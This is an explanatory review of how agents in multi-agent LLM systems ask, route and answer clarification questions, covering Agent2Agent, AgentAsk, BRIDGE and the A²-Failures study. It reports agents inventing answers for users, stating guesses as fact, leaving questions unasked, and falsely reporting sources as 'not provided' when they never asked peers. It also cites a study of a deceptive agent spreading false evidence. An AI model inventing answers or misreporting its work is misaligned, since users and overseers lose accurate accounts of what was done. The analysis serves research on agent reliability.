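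These outputs are Vstorm's illustrations, not records of actual runs, so they don't show how often a model would answer like this. But Vstorm presents them as the tool working normally. By the standard of the customer list, both answers are invented, and the analyst that receives "Q4 2024" from its orchestrator has no reason to flag it as an assumption.

Neither of Vstorm's guides to questions describes how the orchestrator can pass a question on to a human. This seems possible without changing the library, at least in asynchronous mode. In the mobile app example, the task is still waiting when the user starts a new turn, so the orchestrator could end its turn by repeating the planning agent's question, wait for the user's reply and send it back with answer_subagent. In synchronous mode, the orchestrator would need its own tool to reach the user mid-run.

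The larger obstacle is that, in the example, Vstorm instructs the orchestrator to answer whenever a task is waiting and gives it no alternative for a question it can't answer. A developer could fix this by adding one sentence telling it to answer from the conversation or the files if the answer is there and otherwise to ask the user. Letting the orchestrator reply that it doesn't know would also help.

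Vstorm gives better advice on how to write questions. A subagent should ask one thing at a time, explain the context and offer options where it can. In one sample question, the subagent explains that the data has gross and net revenue columns and asks which to use for calculating the margin. The exporting agent could similarly ask whether last login or last purchase decides if a customer is active. An orchestrator would be less likely to miss the ambiguity in this question than in a bare "What does active mean?". However, Vstorm also advises against asking about minor details that a subagent can reasonably infer, and a subagent might well decide that the meaning of "active customers" is one of them.

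### Agent2Agent: from working to input required

ChatDev and ask_parent connect agents inside one developer's program. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for connecting agents built by different teams, which may run on different systems. Google published it in April 2025. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) dates the final version 1.0 to 12 March 2026.

In A2A, the client is the program or agent that sends a task, and the server is the agent that works on it. If the maker of the old customer database offered its own exporting agent, the company's orchestrator would be the client and the exporting agent the server. The client can see a published description of the server and the task's ID and current state, but not the server's tools, memory or plans. The orchestrator would therefore learn about the two columns only if the exporting agent mentioned them in its question.

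A task in version 1.0 can be in one of nine states. Four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Two are active, submitted and working. Two more, which Ghumare calls interrupted, are for a server that needs input and a server that needs authentication. The ninth is a technical placeholder. A question about the customer list would take the task through these steps:

1. The client calls SendMessage with the instruction to export active customers. The server creates a task, gives it an ID and starts working.
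2. The exporting agent finds two possible columns. It changes the state to TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED and attaches its question.
3. The client receives the question. By default, SendMessage does not return until the task is either finished or interrupted, so the change of state ends the client's wait.
4. The client sends a second message with the answer and the same task ID, which tells the server that the message belongs to the existing task.
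5. The task goes back to working and then, if nothing else is missing, to completed.

General Intelligence Systems' *Multi-Turn Conversation* gives a small working example. A client asks an agent to research quantum computing, and the agent first returns a task that requires input. The agent completes the task after the client confirms.

The third step is different if the client doesn't wait. Ghumare considers waiting, the default, sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job. A client can set SendMessage to return immediately, but then it has to learn of the question by checking the task's state at intervals, keeping a connection open for updates, or having the server notify it at a web address. Servers need not support the last two. The longer the task, the more likely that a question will get through only if the client's developer has planned for one.

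### Who supplies the input

The state's name doesn't specify who should respond. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* says it means that the agent "requires additional user input to proceed", but in A2A "user" doesn't necessarily mean a person. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which sets out the data model of version 1.0, the role "user" marks any message from the client to the server, and the client may be an agent with no person watching.

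Earlier documents are consistent with this. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 0.2.1 (May 2025), refers to input "from the client/user" and defines a client as an application or agent acting for a user or another system. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a guide from July 2025, an agent that meets an ambiguity "will ask the client for clarification". The protocol therefore directs the question to the client, and the client's developer decides whether the client asks a person, looks up the answer or lets a model make one up.

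The server can't easily determine whether the user or the orchestrator supplied an answer. If the user replies that a customer becomes inactive two years after the last purchase, the message reaches the exporting agent with the role "user", and it has the same role if the orchestrator invents that rule. A client could state who supplied the answer in the message or in a free field for additional data, but the data model has no dedicated field for this. Adding one would be a modest change and would let the exporting agent flag a rule that came from a model.

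Not every answer should have to come from a human. In an example from *Life of a Task*, a client orders a picture of a sailboat and then asks for the boat to be red. Suppose the server had made several pictures and it was unclear which one the client meant. The guide expects the server to try to resolve the ambiguity first, since it made the pictures and knows most about them. If it can't, a client that has followed the conversation could often answer.

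Some developers do include a human in the process. In EMQX's design *Send Follow-Up Turns Using Task.context_id and Resume Interrupted Tasks*, the client agent prompts the user before resuming an interrupted task. This design covers only one client, and another could handle the same state differently.

If nobody answers, the task stays paused. The client can still cancel it, and the state diagram in *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* also allows a waiting task to fail. Both outcomes are final, and a message to a finished task produces an error, so a late answer requires a new task. The client can link the new task to the earlier conversation, so the exporting agent may not have to start from nothing. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol* also pauses for an answer, but it attaches a default answer and a time limit to the question. In A2A, the length of the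 wait depends largely on the client's software.

### AG2 and Workato

AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, passes the question to a human. According to AG2's *Advanced*, as of November 2026, its client calls a function named hitl_hook ("hitl" stands for "human in the loop") when a task enters the input-required state. The function's reply goes back to the server, and the same turn continues. The server may send several questions in one task.

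In AG2's example, the function waits for somebody to type a reply at the keyboard. A developer could instead write a function that calls a model, so the framework doesn't guarantee that a person will answer, though it makes that the obvious choice. The printed function displays only a fixed phrase saying that the server requests input, so a developer who copies it should check that the person also sees the actual question.

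This arrangement is close to ideal for asking what "inactive" means, because the question goes from the exporting agent's server to the user without an orchestrator that might answer on the user's behalf. It works less well for the date format, because the user has to make a choice that an orchestrator could have made. AG2 also keeps the server's question out of the final response, so an orchestrator that reads only this response may never learn how the user defined "inactive" and would have to ask again before briefing another agent on the same customers.

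By default, AG2's client waits indefinitely for the human. This avoids guessing, but a user who leaves for the weekend will find the export unfinished on Monday. The developer can set a time limit instead.

AG2 handles a request for authentication differently. It raises an error, and the developer must supply the credentials by a separate route and try again. A model could hardly get past this step by guessing, since an invented password fails at the first login. An invented definition of "inactive" is harder to detect because the resulting customer list looks normal.

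The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, has a comparable feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server request information from the user through the client. A draft extension of the protocol for longer tasks also has an input-required status for a task that is waiting for the client.

Workato sells software for building automated business processes, which it calls recipes. Workato's *A2A Protocol* describes an action that lets a recipe send a task to an A2A agent. The recipe's author chooses whether the action waits for the result. If it waits, it checks once a minute whether the task has reached a final state. If the task hasn't reached one within 300 seconds, or within a different limit set by the author, the action fails with an error.

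A task that requires input has not reached a final state. Workato doesn't explicitly say what the waiting action does with such a task, but read literally, its description suggests that the action keeps checking until the time runs out. In that case, the exporting agent might ask its question within the first minute, and the recipe would report a timeout four minutes later. Someone investigating the error might conclude that the agent was too slow. The failed action also may not return the task's ID, which a recipe needs to send an answer.

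The connector's other mode avoids this. The action returns the task's ID immediately, and the recipe checks the task's state later with a separate action. If the state is input required, the recipe can resume the task by sending a new message with the same ID, as Workato documents. Whoever builds the recipe still has to add a step in between that sends the question to someone who can answer it.

Workato's description uses names from before version 1.0, such as the method message/send, which according to the Agentic AI Foundation has since become SendMessage. The connector is therefore evidence of how a client can mishandle the pause, not of how version 1.0 behaves. In version 1.0, a client that simply waited for SendMessage would receive the question by default. But a developer can still make much the same mistake by having SendMessage return immediately and then checking only for the four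 final states.

The sample client in Ghumare's guide gets part of this right. It discards the task's ID only once the task reaches a final state, so the next message would continue a paused task. Like AG2's example, however, the printed code doesn't display the question, because it shows the name of the new state but not the message that came with it.

An exporting agent could correctly return the same input-required state to AG2 and to Workato and get different results. With AG2 the user would probably see a prompt, while a Workato recipe in waiting mode would probably end in an error. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that changing the transport protocol between agents did not systematically change the outcome, which is consistent with so much depending on the software at either end. The most useful change to a Workato recipe would be a branch that recognises the input-required state and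 sends the exporting agent's question to the person who ordered the export.

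## AgentAsk: a trained module that adds questions at handoffs

The channels in ChatDev, Vstorm's library and Agent2Agent help only if an agent recognizes that it needs to ask. An exporting agent that mistakes "active customers" for a category in the database will not use any of them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore use a separate model to detect when a question is needed. Their module, AgentAsk, which they proposed in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, reads each message between agents before delivery and decides whether to ask a question, what to ask and whom. The agents need no tool for asking, and the developer can leave the rest of the system unchanged.

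AgentAsk addresses a real weakness, since the MAST taxonomy lists failing to ask for clarification as a separate type of failure. It is harder to tell how much AgentAsk helps, because its average accuracy gain was under one percentage point in the October paper and over three points in the January one, and the test problems were not designed to need facts that only a user could supply.

### Four types of error

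Lin and colleagues audited 824 logs of multi-agent runs, message by message, to find out what the module should look for. They sorted the errors into four types.

A data gap is a missing detail that the next agent would have to guess, such as a unit, a range or a boundary case. In one example, the task was to write a function that extends a string into the shortest palindrome beginning with it. The agent's plan didn't cover an empty string, which would have crashed the code.

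Referential drift occurs when a name or symbol stops referring to the same thing from one message to the next. For example, an agent may use T for one person's score without saying which round the score is from, and later apply it to the wrong round.

Signal corruption is a wrong value, unit or structure that the next agent takes as correct. In one problem, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent took a quarter of the whole book instead and passed on "50 pages left" when the correct number was 60.

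A capability gap means an agent lacks the skill, tool or role for its step. For example, an agent in the role of mathematical analyst had to write a function but sent a general description of the approach instead of code.

Only data gaps and referential drift call for a clarification request. For signal corruption, the module's question is closer to a correction, and for a capability gap, it is a proposal to give the work to another agent.

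| Error type | Share in the audit | Share in the test runs | Settled by one question in the test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | 29.1% | 36.8% | 72.5% |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | 20.7% | 56.4% |
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | 11.6% | 44.8% |

Unlike the audit figures, which cover errors in existing logs, the test figures cover the times AgentAsk stepped in. The module may well ask about some error types more readily than others, so the test figures are not a second estimate of how common each type is. Because both sets add up to 100 percent, neither shows how many messages contained an error.

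Overall, a single question settled about 65 percent of cases in the test runs. Capability gaps were settled least often, probably because a question can't give an agent a skill it lacks, and another agent has to redo the work.

### One decision for each message

At each handoff, AgentAsk sees the user's query or the current subgoal, the names of the sender and receiver, the message, and a short history of their exchange. Its decision has three parts:

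a = (z, v, q)

Here z is 1 if the module asks and 0 if it lets the message through unchanged, v is the addressee, and q is the question. The module's instructions are to request the smallest missing piece of information, usually from the sender. It should not ask when the value is obvious from the context, when the receiver can fix the problem without new information, or when one short question would not reduce the uncertainty much.

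The October version could ask only the sender or the receiver. The January instructions allow questions to any agent in the system. This would help with the customer list, because the January version could ask the importing agent for the table name before the orchestrator's brief reached the exporting agent. Neither version can ask the user.

One appendix case shows the process from start to finish. Tank and Emma hunt for Easter eggs in two rounds. In the first round, Tank finds 10 more than Emma. In the second, Emma finds 60, twice as many as Tank, and Tank finds 20 fewer than in her own first round. Together with six other people they collect 400 eggs, and the task is to work out how many the other six found.

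An agent called MathAnalyst turned this into equations for an agent called Mathematician. With T for Tank, E for Emma and a number for the round, it wrote T₂ = E₁ − 20, which subtracts the 20 eggs from Emma's first round instead of Tank's. AgentAsk held the message back and asked MathAnalyst whether "20 less" meant T₂ = T₁ − 20 and "twice as many" meant E₂ = 2T₂. MathAnalyst corrected its equations. With E₂ = 60, these give T₂ = 30, T₁ = 50 and E₁ = 40, so Tank and Emma found 180 eggs and the others found 220. With the original equation, Mathematician would have calculated 200 for the others.

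MathAnalyst could answer because it had access to the problem. It also had little left to work out, because AgentAsk's question already contained the correct equation. AgentAsk must have analyzed the problem more accurately than MathAnalyst to ask that question. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a second model checking the work rather than from anything the answerer adds. Comparing AgentAsk with a module that only returned each suspicious message with a request to check it would help separate the two effects.

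### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues want the module to improve results without asking too much. They write this as an optimisation problem:

maximise E[U(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B

Here τ is the series of handoffs and decisions in one task, U measures success, C is the time and tokens that the questions add, and B is the budget. E is the average over many tasks.

AgentAsk has to read every message, so using a large model would be expensive. Its main version uses Qwen-3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, which Lin and colleagues train in two stages.

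In the first stage, the small model learns to imitate a stronger model's labels. The stronger model goes through logs of earlier runs and labels each handoff with an error type or "none". Where a question is needed, it also writes the question and specifies the agent it should go to. This training teaches the small model what a good question looks like, but not whether asking it would have changed the outcome.

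The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the module makes its own decisions and receives rewards for them. After each handoff, the reward has three parts:

- For a question that settles the matter, the module receives +1. If the next step still needs clarification, it receives −1, and if the module did not ask, it receives 0.
- For repeated questions, the module pays a penalty of λ × max(c − 1, 0), where c counts its recent questions. With the default λ of 0.4, the first question is free, a second raises the penalty to 0.4 and a third to 0.8.
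- For a short question in the required format, it receives a small bonus.

The module also receives a reward at the end of the task if the final answer is correct. The training method, E-GRPO, generates several possible decisions for the same handoff and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It then spreads the final reward over all the handoffs in the task. Another term keeps the module from drifting too far from what it learned by imitation.

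The reward for settling the matter has a serious weakness. A needless question earns +1 whenever the next step would have been clear anyway, while staying silent earns nothing. An invented answer can also earn +1, because it gives the receiving agent a clear rule, so nothing further seems to need clarification.

The final reward should correct some of this, because a false answer will often lead to a wrong result. But the reward is imprecise when the method spreads it over every handoff, and it requires someone to know the correct result in advance. A mathematics benchmark comes with an answer key, but for the customer list, only the user could say whether the result was right.

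Lin and colleagues tested the parts of this training in October by using different clarifiers with MasRouter, one of the multi-agent frameworks in the study, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Clarifier | Accuracy | Increase in latency | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.26% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, imitation only | 93.64% | 6% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, both stages | 94.23% | 5% | 5.0% |
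| Qwen-3-4B, imitation only | 93.99% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, both stages | 94.72% | 3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.62% | 18% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.34% | 34% | 38.0% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the Qwen version's gain from 0.73 to 1.46 points and slightly reduced its cost. The trained Qwen version did about as well as GPT-4o-mini at roughly a quarter of the extra cost. This is the best argument for training a small model, although the differences are small and the table gives no margins of error.

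Lin and colleagues raised the penalty for repeated questions (λ) from 0.2 to 0.8. As expected, the extra cost fell from 5.6 to 3.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 94.85 to 94.38 percent.

The January paper also compares E-GRPO with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Its PPO rows are identical to its rows for no clarifier, which looks more like a copying error than a result, so the comparison is little evidence that E-GRPO is better.

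### The results in October and January

The main experiment added AgentAsk to four multi-agent frameworks: GPTSwarm, AFlow, MaAS and MasRouter. The five benchmarks were GSM8K and the harder MATH for mathematics, MMLU for multiple-choice knowledge questions, and HumanEval and MBPP for short programming tasks. Lin and colleagues trained the module only with MasRouter, so the experiment also tests whether its training carries over to the other three frameworks.

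All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a July 2024 model that is now several generations behind. Newer models make fewer mistakes like the one in the Easter egg problem, so a clarifier would have fewer to catch on these benchmarks.

The table shows the range of average gains across the four frameworks, in percentage points:

| Version of the paper | AgentAsk | GPT-5 as the clarifier |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.50 to 0.76 | 1.30 to 1.78 |
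| January 2026 | 3.29 to 3.45 | 4.40 to 4.69 |

*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, July 2026), published at a computational linguistics conference, claims in its abstract that AgentAsk improves accuracy by "up to 4.69%". That figure matches the best average gain for GPT-5. AgentAsk's own highest average gain is 3.45 points, and its largest gain on any one benchmark is 4.51 points. The abstract also puts the added latency and cost below 10 percent, but latency rises by 16 to 19 percent in some of the January results.

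The larger problem is that AgentAsk's average gains are at least four times as large in the January version as in the October one. A change in the experiments could explain this, but the January version also contains gains much closer to the October ones. With Llama as the small model, or with imitation alone, the improvement is mostly below one point. If all of these figures are right, most of the benefit depends on combining Qwen with reinforcement learning, a combination that had a much smaller advantage in October. Some of the January gains also don't match the accuracy figures printed beside them.

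AgentAsk probably does improve accuracy on these benchmarks. In the October results, accuracy rose in 17 of the 20 combinations of framework and benchmark and fell by at most a third of a point in the other three. But relying on a gain of more than about half a point would be unwise until someone else reproduces the January results.

### Problems that contain their own answers

A benchmark problem normally has one correct answer, so its statement has to contain or imply whatever the solver needs. The palindrome task, for example, gave the empty string as a test case. An agent that receives a question from AgentAsk can usually answer it by rereading the problem, so the experiment tests questions whose answers are already available within the system.

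The case closest to an unclear intention is a problem about a tree that is 100 metres tall at the end of 2017 and grows 10 percent a year. The question is "how long" it has grown by the end of 2019. An agent in the role of economist took this literally and answered two years. AgentAsk told another agent that "the user asks for the growth amount (height increase), not elapsed time", and that agent calculated 21 metres.

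Lin and colleagues classify this as a capability gap, but the economist could presumably have multiplied 100 by 1.1 twice. The error came from misinterpreting a badly worded problem. AgentAsk had no way to ask the user what they meant and stated a guess as fact. The guess was a good one, because the height and growth rate would otherwise be irrelevant.

The same behaviour could do harm in the customer list example. AgentAsk might recognise "export active customers" as a data gap and ask the orchestrator for a definition. If the orchestrator invented one, the vague brief would become precise but possibly wrong.

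AgentAsk may also run too early to raise the right question. It checks the brief before the exporting agent opens the database and finds the two possible columns, and it has no other message to check until the result comes back. A question then could still prevent a bad import, but the export would already be finished.

It would be sensible to let the module address questions to the user as well. Its training would then also need tasks in which no agent knows the answer, so that it could learn when to escalate. In October, Lin and colleagues named human involvement as future work. Two other projects train models to ask about the user's intention, though not at handoffs between agents: *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a simulated user who knows the intended meaning, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions that reduce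 uncertainty about the user's goal.

### Later systems compare asking with not asking

In *BRIDGE*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, also called BRIDGE, with AgentAsk's approach on two newer models, GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They object that clarifying unselectively wastes tokens on details that don't matter and can spoil work that was already correct.

BRIDGE achieved better results, but Su and colleagues recreated AgentAsk with a prompt instead of using the trained four-billion-parameter model. Their test therefore leaves out the training that is supposed to prevent needless questions. The objection still partly applies to the trained module, because its reward can favour a question that made no difference.

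BRIDGE estimates in advance whether intervening is worthwhile. Su and colleagues take recorded runs, introduce a communication fault, and continue each run twice from the same point, once with a repair and once without. They count a repair as helpful if only the repaired run succeeds and as harmful if only the unrepaired run does. They found that 87.5 percent of repairs made without selection used tokens without improving the result.

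During a real task, BRIDGE intervenes only if this record suggests that intervening will help with the kind of fault it has found. One possible repair is to ask the sender for the missing information. BRIDGE then checks whether the information has arrived and, if not, delivers the original message. On SILO-BENCH, which tests how well agents exchange information, the success rate rose from 63.3 to 75.6 percent with DeepSeek's model and from 68.9 to 77.8 percent with GPT-5.6-Terra.

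BRIDGE also needs a list of the facts a task requires and the agent responsible for each. With that list, it could ask the importing agent for the table name. But no agent is responsible for what the user means by "inactive", so BRIDGE would probably have nobody to ask and would pass on the vague brief. BRIDGE wouldn't invent an answer, but the exporting agent would still have to guess.

*Ask on Demand* (2026) applies a similar comparison to agents that work on the same task in parallel. An agent writes its own question and states what it needs, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. A 0.6-billion-parameter model then approves or refuses the question.

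To train this small model, the experimenters restored the exact state in which an agent had wanted to ask something. They continued the run once with the question allowed and once with it refused, and repeated this pair five to twenty times for each question. The model learned to approve a question if asking improved the team's average score, or left the score unchanged and reduced the cost. A question therefore gets no credit for a success that would have happened anyway, which improves on AgentAsk's reward.

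*Ask on Demand* also has more safeguards for answers. The software searches the other agents' records and selects the agent with the most relevant passage. That agent answers from the retrieved excerpts and quotes them, so the questioner can check the evidence. It may also reply that it can't answer. If the search finds nothing relevant, the software reports that without asking any agent.

Developers could also train the agents themselves to ask. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) does this with small models and an artificial task in which each agent knows only some of the ratings for several options. For example, one agent may know option A's safety rating, and a teammate has to ask for it unless the first agent offers it. In some versions the agents are told who holds a missing rating, and in others they have to find out.

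The training program scores the agents' messages and also collects private answers from each agent during and after the discussion. These answers include totals that the agent calculates from the ratings available to it, so they show whether it used what its teammates told it. AgentAsk's reward for settling a question does not directly check whether an agent uses the answer it receives.

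## Agents with private files: the A²-Failures study

AgentAsk and the systems that followed it add or filter questions on the agents' behalf. In October 2026, Shekkizhar and colleagues, from Salesforce and four universities, studied agents that had to decide for themselves whether to ask and whom. Each agent could send messages and had files that the others could not open. From more than 2,500 recorded runs, the researchers derived a list of twenty kinds of failure, which they call A²-Failures. Several begin when an agent fails to ask a question, or asks an agent that doesn't have the relevant document.

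### The experiment

Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. The combinations were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, and the programming tool Cursor with Grok 4.6. All the models were current in mid-2026, so the failures can't be attributed to outdated models. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment with its own documents, credentials and tools. A hub outside the containers relayed messages between the agents.

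The 488 scenarios fall into eight families:

| Family | Interests of the agents' principals | What each agent keeps private | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work | Shared | Documents | 224 |
| Customer relations (CRM) | Shared | Records | 48 |
| Risk management | Shared | Web access or a credential | 19 |
| Growing company team | Shared | Its own context | 83 |
| Software engineering | Partly shared | Data, rules and policies | 46 |
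| Security incidents | Partly shared | Evidence or a cover-up memo | 10 |
| Commerce | Opposed | Prices, stock and policies | 32 |
| Contract negotiation | Opposed | Pricing and performance data | 26 |

The legal family is the most useful for studying clarification requests. In it, a lead agent has to write a document, such as a memo comparing estimates of market share, and specialist agents hold some of the sources it needs.

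The agents had four tools for working together:

- `a2a_list_agents` shows an agent which peers it can reach and what they can do, according to their own descriptions.
- `a2a_send_message` writes to one peer or to all of them. The sender can carry on at once or wait for a reply up to a time limit. If the time runs out, it gets a notice instead of an error.
- `a2a_wait_for_messages` pauses the agent until at least one message arrives.
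- `a2a_task_complete` files the final document and ends the exchange. Only the lead has this tool.

A lead could therefore ask a question, wait for the answer and use it in the document. It could also file the document before all the replies had arrived.

The researchers scored each run at three layers. L0 records what happened in the containers, such as which files an agent opened. L1 grades the final document or database entry. L2 assesses each agent's conduct in its messages, including whether it disclosed something it should have kept private. A lead that writes that it never received a report may get credit at L1 for pointing out the gap, even if the logs show that a peer had the report and the lead never asked for it.

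Most of the tagging was automatic. The researchers checked the most important tags against the logs and had people review as many others as they could, but acknowledge they may have missed some failures. They also can't separate a harness's effect from its model's because, for instance, the Claude models ran only in Claude Code. They therefore claim only that these failures occur, not how common each one is across configurations.

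### Leads that contact nobody

Some of the silent leads (D1 in the taxonomy) gave reasons for not writing to their peers. One Claude lead was preparing a litigation hold notice, which tells staff to preserve documents for a lawsuit. It contacted none of its four specialists because they had "no role in this deliverable". Another Claude lead was reviewing an employee handbook. It noted that neither peer had assigned the work and saw no reason to send them privileged material.

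Both leads seem to have treated the directory as a list of colleagues who might want the finished document, without considering that these colleagues might have sources for it. The second lead was sensibly cautious about privileged material, but it could have asked its colleagues which files they had without revealing anything about its own.

The Codex leads gave no such reasons. In the 46 runs where they sent no messages, they never mentioned the listed agents. One lead, while drafting a fee letter, noticed that its folder was missing a commitment letter, which the communications analyst had. The lead worked around the gap and planned to state the limitation prominently.

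Shekkizhar and colleagues consider the silent lead a sharper form of failure mode 2.2 in the MAST taxonomy, the failure to ask for clarification.

To see what prompts a lead to ask, the researchers varied whether the legal assignments (D2) named the peer that held a missing document. The lead tended to send messages only when the assignment named the peer, although it could consult the directory in both cases. This is some of the study's firmer evidence, because it compares runs of the same scenario.

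In their introduction, the researchers make the stronger claim that agents query peers only when the task explicitly directs them to. Their own excerpts include an exception. A Codex lead's assignment mentioned eight attached sources, but its folder contained four. Although the assignment did not specify who had the rest, the lead asked the communications analyst whether it had them and requested the filenames. The stated total probably helped, because it made the gap easy to see.

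Clear wording doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask a question either. In a condition labelled "forced", a Claude lead agent never contacted the only other agent, which held the zoning rules the lead was supposed to apply.

It still makes sense for the brief to name the agent that has a missing fact. In the customer list example, the orchestrator could tell the exporting agent that the importing agent knows the table name. That takes one sentence, but the orchestrator has to know which agent has the answer. Such directions can also go out of date. In the scenarios with a growing company team, new agents often disrupted a division of work that had previously functioned.

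### Questions to a peer without the file

In a misdirected request (G1), an agent asks a peer to analyse the asker's own material instead of what the peer holds. One Claude lead was comparing leniency rules, under which a company that reports a cartel can receive a lower fine. It briefed a technical specialist on a memo from Brussels that the specialist had never seen. The specialist replied that it had one document, a report on an internal investigation, and that it would rely on that alone and say when the report didn't cover something.

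In a run of the market-share task, the analyst with the single email was even more helpful. Before answering, it listed five sources it did not have, including an expert's report. In other runs of this task, the technical specialist held that report, so the warning gave the lead good reason to ask someone else. Another peer told its lead that the missing contracts were probably on the lead's own machine.

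None of these replies supplied the missing facts, but they did little harm. The peers that worked from assumptions without saying so pose the greater risk. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report how many peers responded in each way, and both of the longer excerpts they print for this failure show a peer that admitted the gap.

A silent answer is especially misleading after a misdirected request. The message includes the lead's account of the memo, so a peer can write a fluent analysis without seeing the original. If the lead has misread the memo, the analysis will probably repeat the mistake and look like a specialist's confirmation of it.

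It is better for the lead to first ask which files the peer has, as the Codex lead with four missing sources did. The peer can answer by looking in its own folder, and if it doesn't have the needed file, the lead has ruled out one place to look. If it does, the lead can ask for the filename and the relevant passage, which makes it harder for the peer to answer from assumptions.

### Nobody returns to the source

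The researchers found no run in which an agent re-fetched a document or re-queried a source to test a peer's factual claim (V1). Agents did sometimes repeat calculations. In a negotiation over cloud services, for example, the buyer's agent recalculated the figures before filing. Recalculating can catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong number in the original record.

The finding is less damning where a direct check was impossible, since a lead cannot open a folder in another agent's container. It could ask for a quotation from the file or ask a second peer the same question, but neither is as good as reading the file.

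Other tasks did allow a direct check. In one, every agent had web access and the team had to report the result of the 2026 World Cup final. After receiving reports from two peers, the Claude coordinator filed the result and praised the evidence as "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The result was correct, but the coordinator had relied entirely on its peers and hadn't opened any of the sources itself.

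Agents also need to check a colleague's honest report that it can't do something. In another run of the World Cup task, only a Cursor analyst could reach the web. The sandbox blocked two calls to its built-in fetch tool, and the analyst told its colleague that it had no access. It never tried an ordinary command-line request, which worked for a Codex analyst in a different run (D3). The Cursor team scored zero. A colleague could have asked what the analyst had tried before accepting its answer.

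Agents can also neglect to check files that are open to all of them. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes four Claude Opus 4.7 agents writing a program for a graphics processor. One knew that the chip required data in small tiles, and another had arranged the data in rows. The team pursued several wrong explanations for the resulting error, and none of them opened the second agent's code, though all had permission to read it. The remedy was to add an agent explicitly instructed to read the others' files. This is a single case, but it suggests that giving agents access to each other's files would not by itself make them check each other's work.

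Once an agent accepts a false answer, others may spread it. In experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one deceptive agent with key evidence substantially reduced the group's ability to recover the facts. Honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Several matching replies may therefore come from one source.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that verification happens only when the system itself enforces it. In one of their software tasks, the release procedure compared two versions of a trained model and rejected the first submission because the difference was too large, though later rounds passed. A program can run this kind of check when it has both items to compare, but when an agent describes a private document to a peer, the program has only the description.

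Two proposals try to make such accounts more trustworthy. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) attaches a source, a verification status and a confidence grade to every claim that passes between agents, and an instruction to treat the claim as a hypothesis. According to the paper, evidence often can't settle claims about a sender's private environment, and the important ones go to arbitration. *PCM* (2026) routes an agent's tool calls through a signing service outside the agent's control. This lets the receiver see what the agent did, whereas a signature on the message proves only who sent it.

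With a record of this kind, the exporting agent could confirm that the importing agent had read the table name in its configuration. To trust a definition of "inactive", the exporting agent would also need evidence that the user had approved that definition. *PCM* has a similar requirement for permissions, which must start from terms that a named person has approved.

### Early filing and endless queries

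Leads often filed before hearing back from a peer they had contacted (G2), and this happened in a larger share of runs as team size increased. Larger teams have more outstanding requests, and the peers also start questioning one another.

This happened in a run of the market-share task with a Cursor lead and three specialists. The lead wrote to the financial analyst and the technical specialist. The technical specialist, who had the expert report, then sent its own questions to the financial analyst and the communications analyst. The financial analyst replied to the lead, which filed the memo after four waits. By then the technical specialist had stopped waiting for the financial analyst, and when it tried to send its assessment, the lead was no longer receiving messages. The technical specialist saved the assessment in its own folder.

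When a request times out, the lead gets only a notice, so it can't easily tell whether the peer is still working or will never answer. Agent2Agent's input-required state could show the lead when a peer is itself waiting for information, but the lead would still have to decide how long to wait. Before filing, it could at least tell the specialist about the deadline and ask for any partial results.

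Across 180 contract negotiation runs, teams of four also scored lower than teams of two, whichever of the two models played the buyer. The researchers present this comparison as descriptive, so it does not show that unanswered questions caused the difference.

Some agents had the opposite problem (D4) and repeated a question after a peer had told them the information was unavailable. In the scenarios with a growing team, this could spread until the agents were questioning each other in a loop and never submitted anything. A limit on questions, like the one in Vstorm's library, would end the loop, but the asker would still need to accept "unavailable" as an answer and try a different source or the principal.

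Shekkizhar and colleagues use the same category for answers that an agent receives but doesn't use. In one case, a coordinator obtained a legal record that approved a customer discount on condition that price protection lasted no more than 12 months and renewal increases stayed within 7 percent. The coordinator never passed these conditions to the agent responsible for the customer database, and the final entry failed the checks that depended on them.

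Earlier experiments found similar problems. In the 1,620 experiments of *Silo-Bench* (2026), the benchmark on which Su and colleagues later tested BRIDGE, agents actively exchanged information but consistently failed to combine it. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of programming agents two features to build. The agents, which used the older models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, left direct questions unanswered or sent messages too late to affect a decision.

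### Documents "not provided"

A lead that contacts no other agent may then report something false to its principal. In the market-share task, a Codex lead that had contacted nobody listed an expert's report, a sales spreadsheet and other sources as "Not reviewed because not provided", although the technical specialist had the report and the financial analyst had the spreadsheet. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this a "confident false missing" (G3).

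The lead agent gave the wrong reason for the gap, although flagging a gap is usually better than hiding it. A lawyer who reads "not provided" may ask the client for the report again, or conclude that nobody has it. If the lead had written "I have not asked the other agents for it", that would have been accurate, and the lawyer would have known how to fill the gap.

A customer-relations coordinator made the same mistake. It left a case pending, saying that four other agents had not issued their records. One of them was the marketing agent, but none of the four messages the coordinator sent in that run went to that agent. An outside reader would need the logs to tell such a statement from a deliberate lie.

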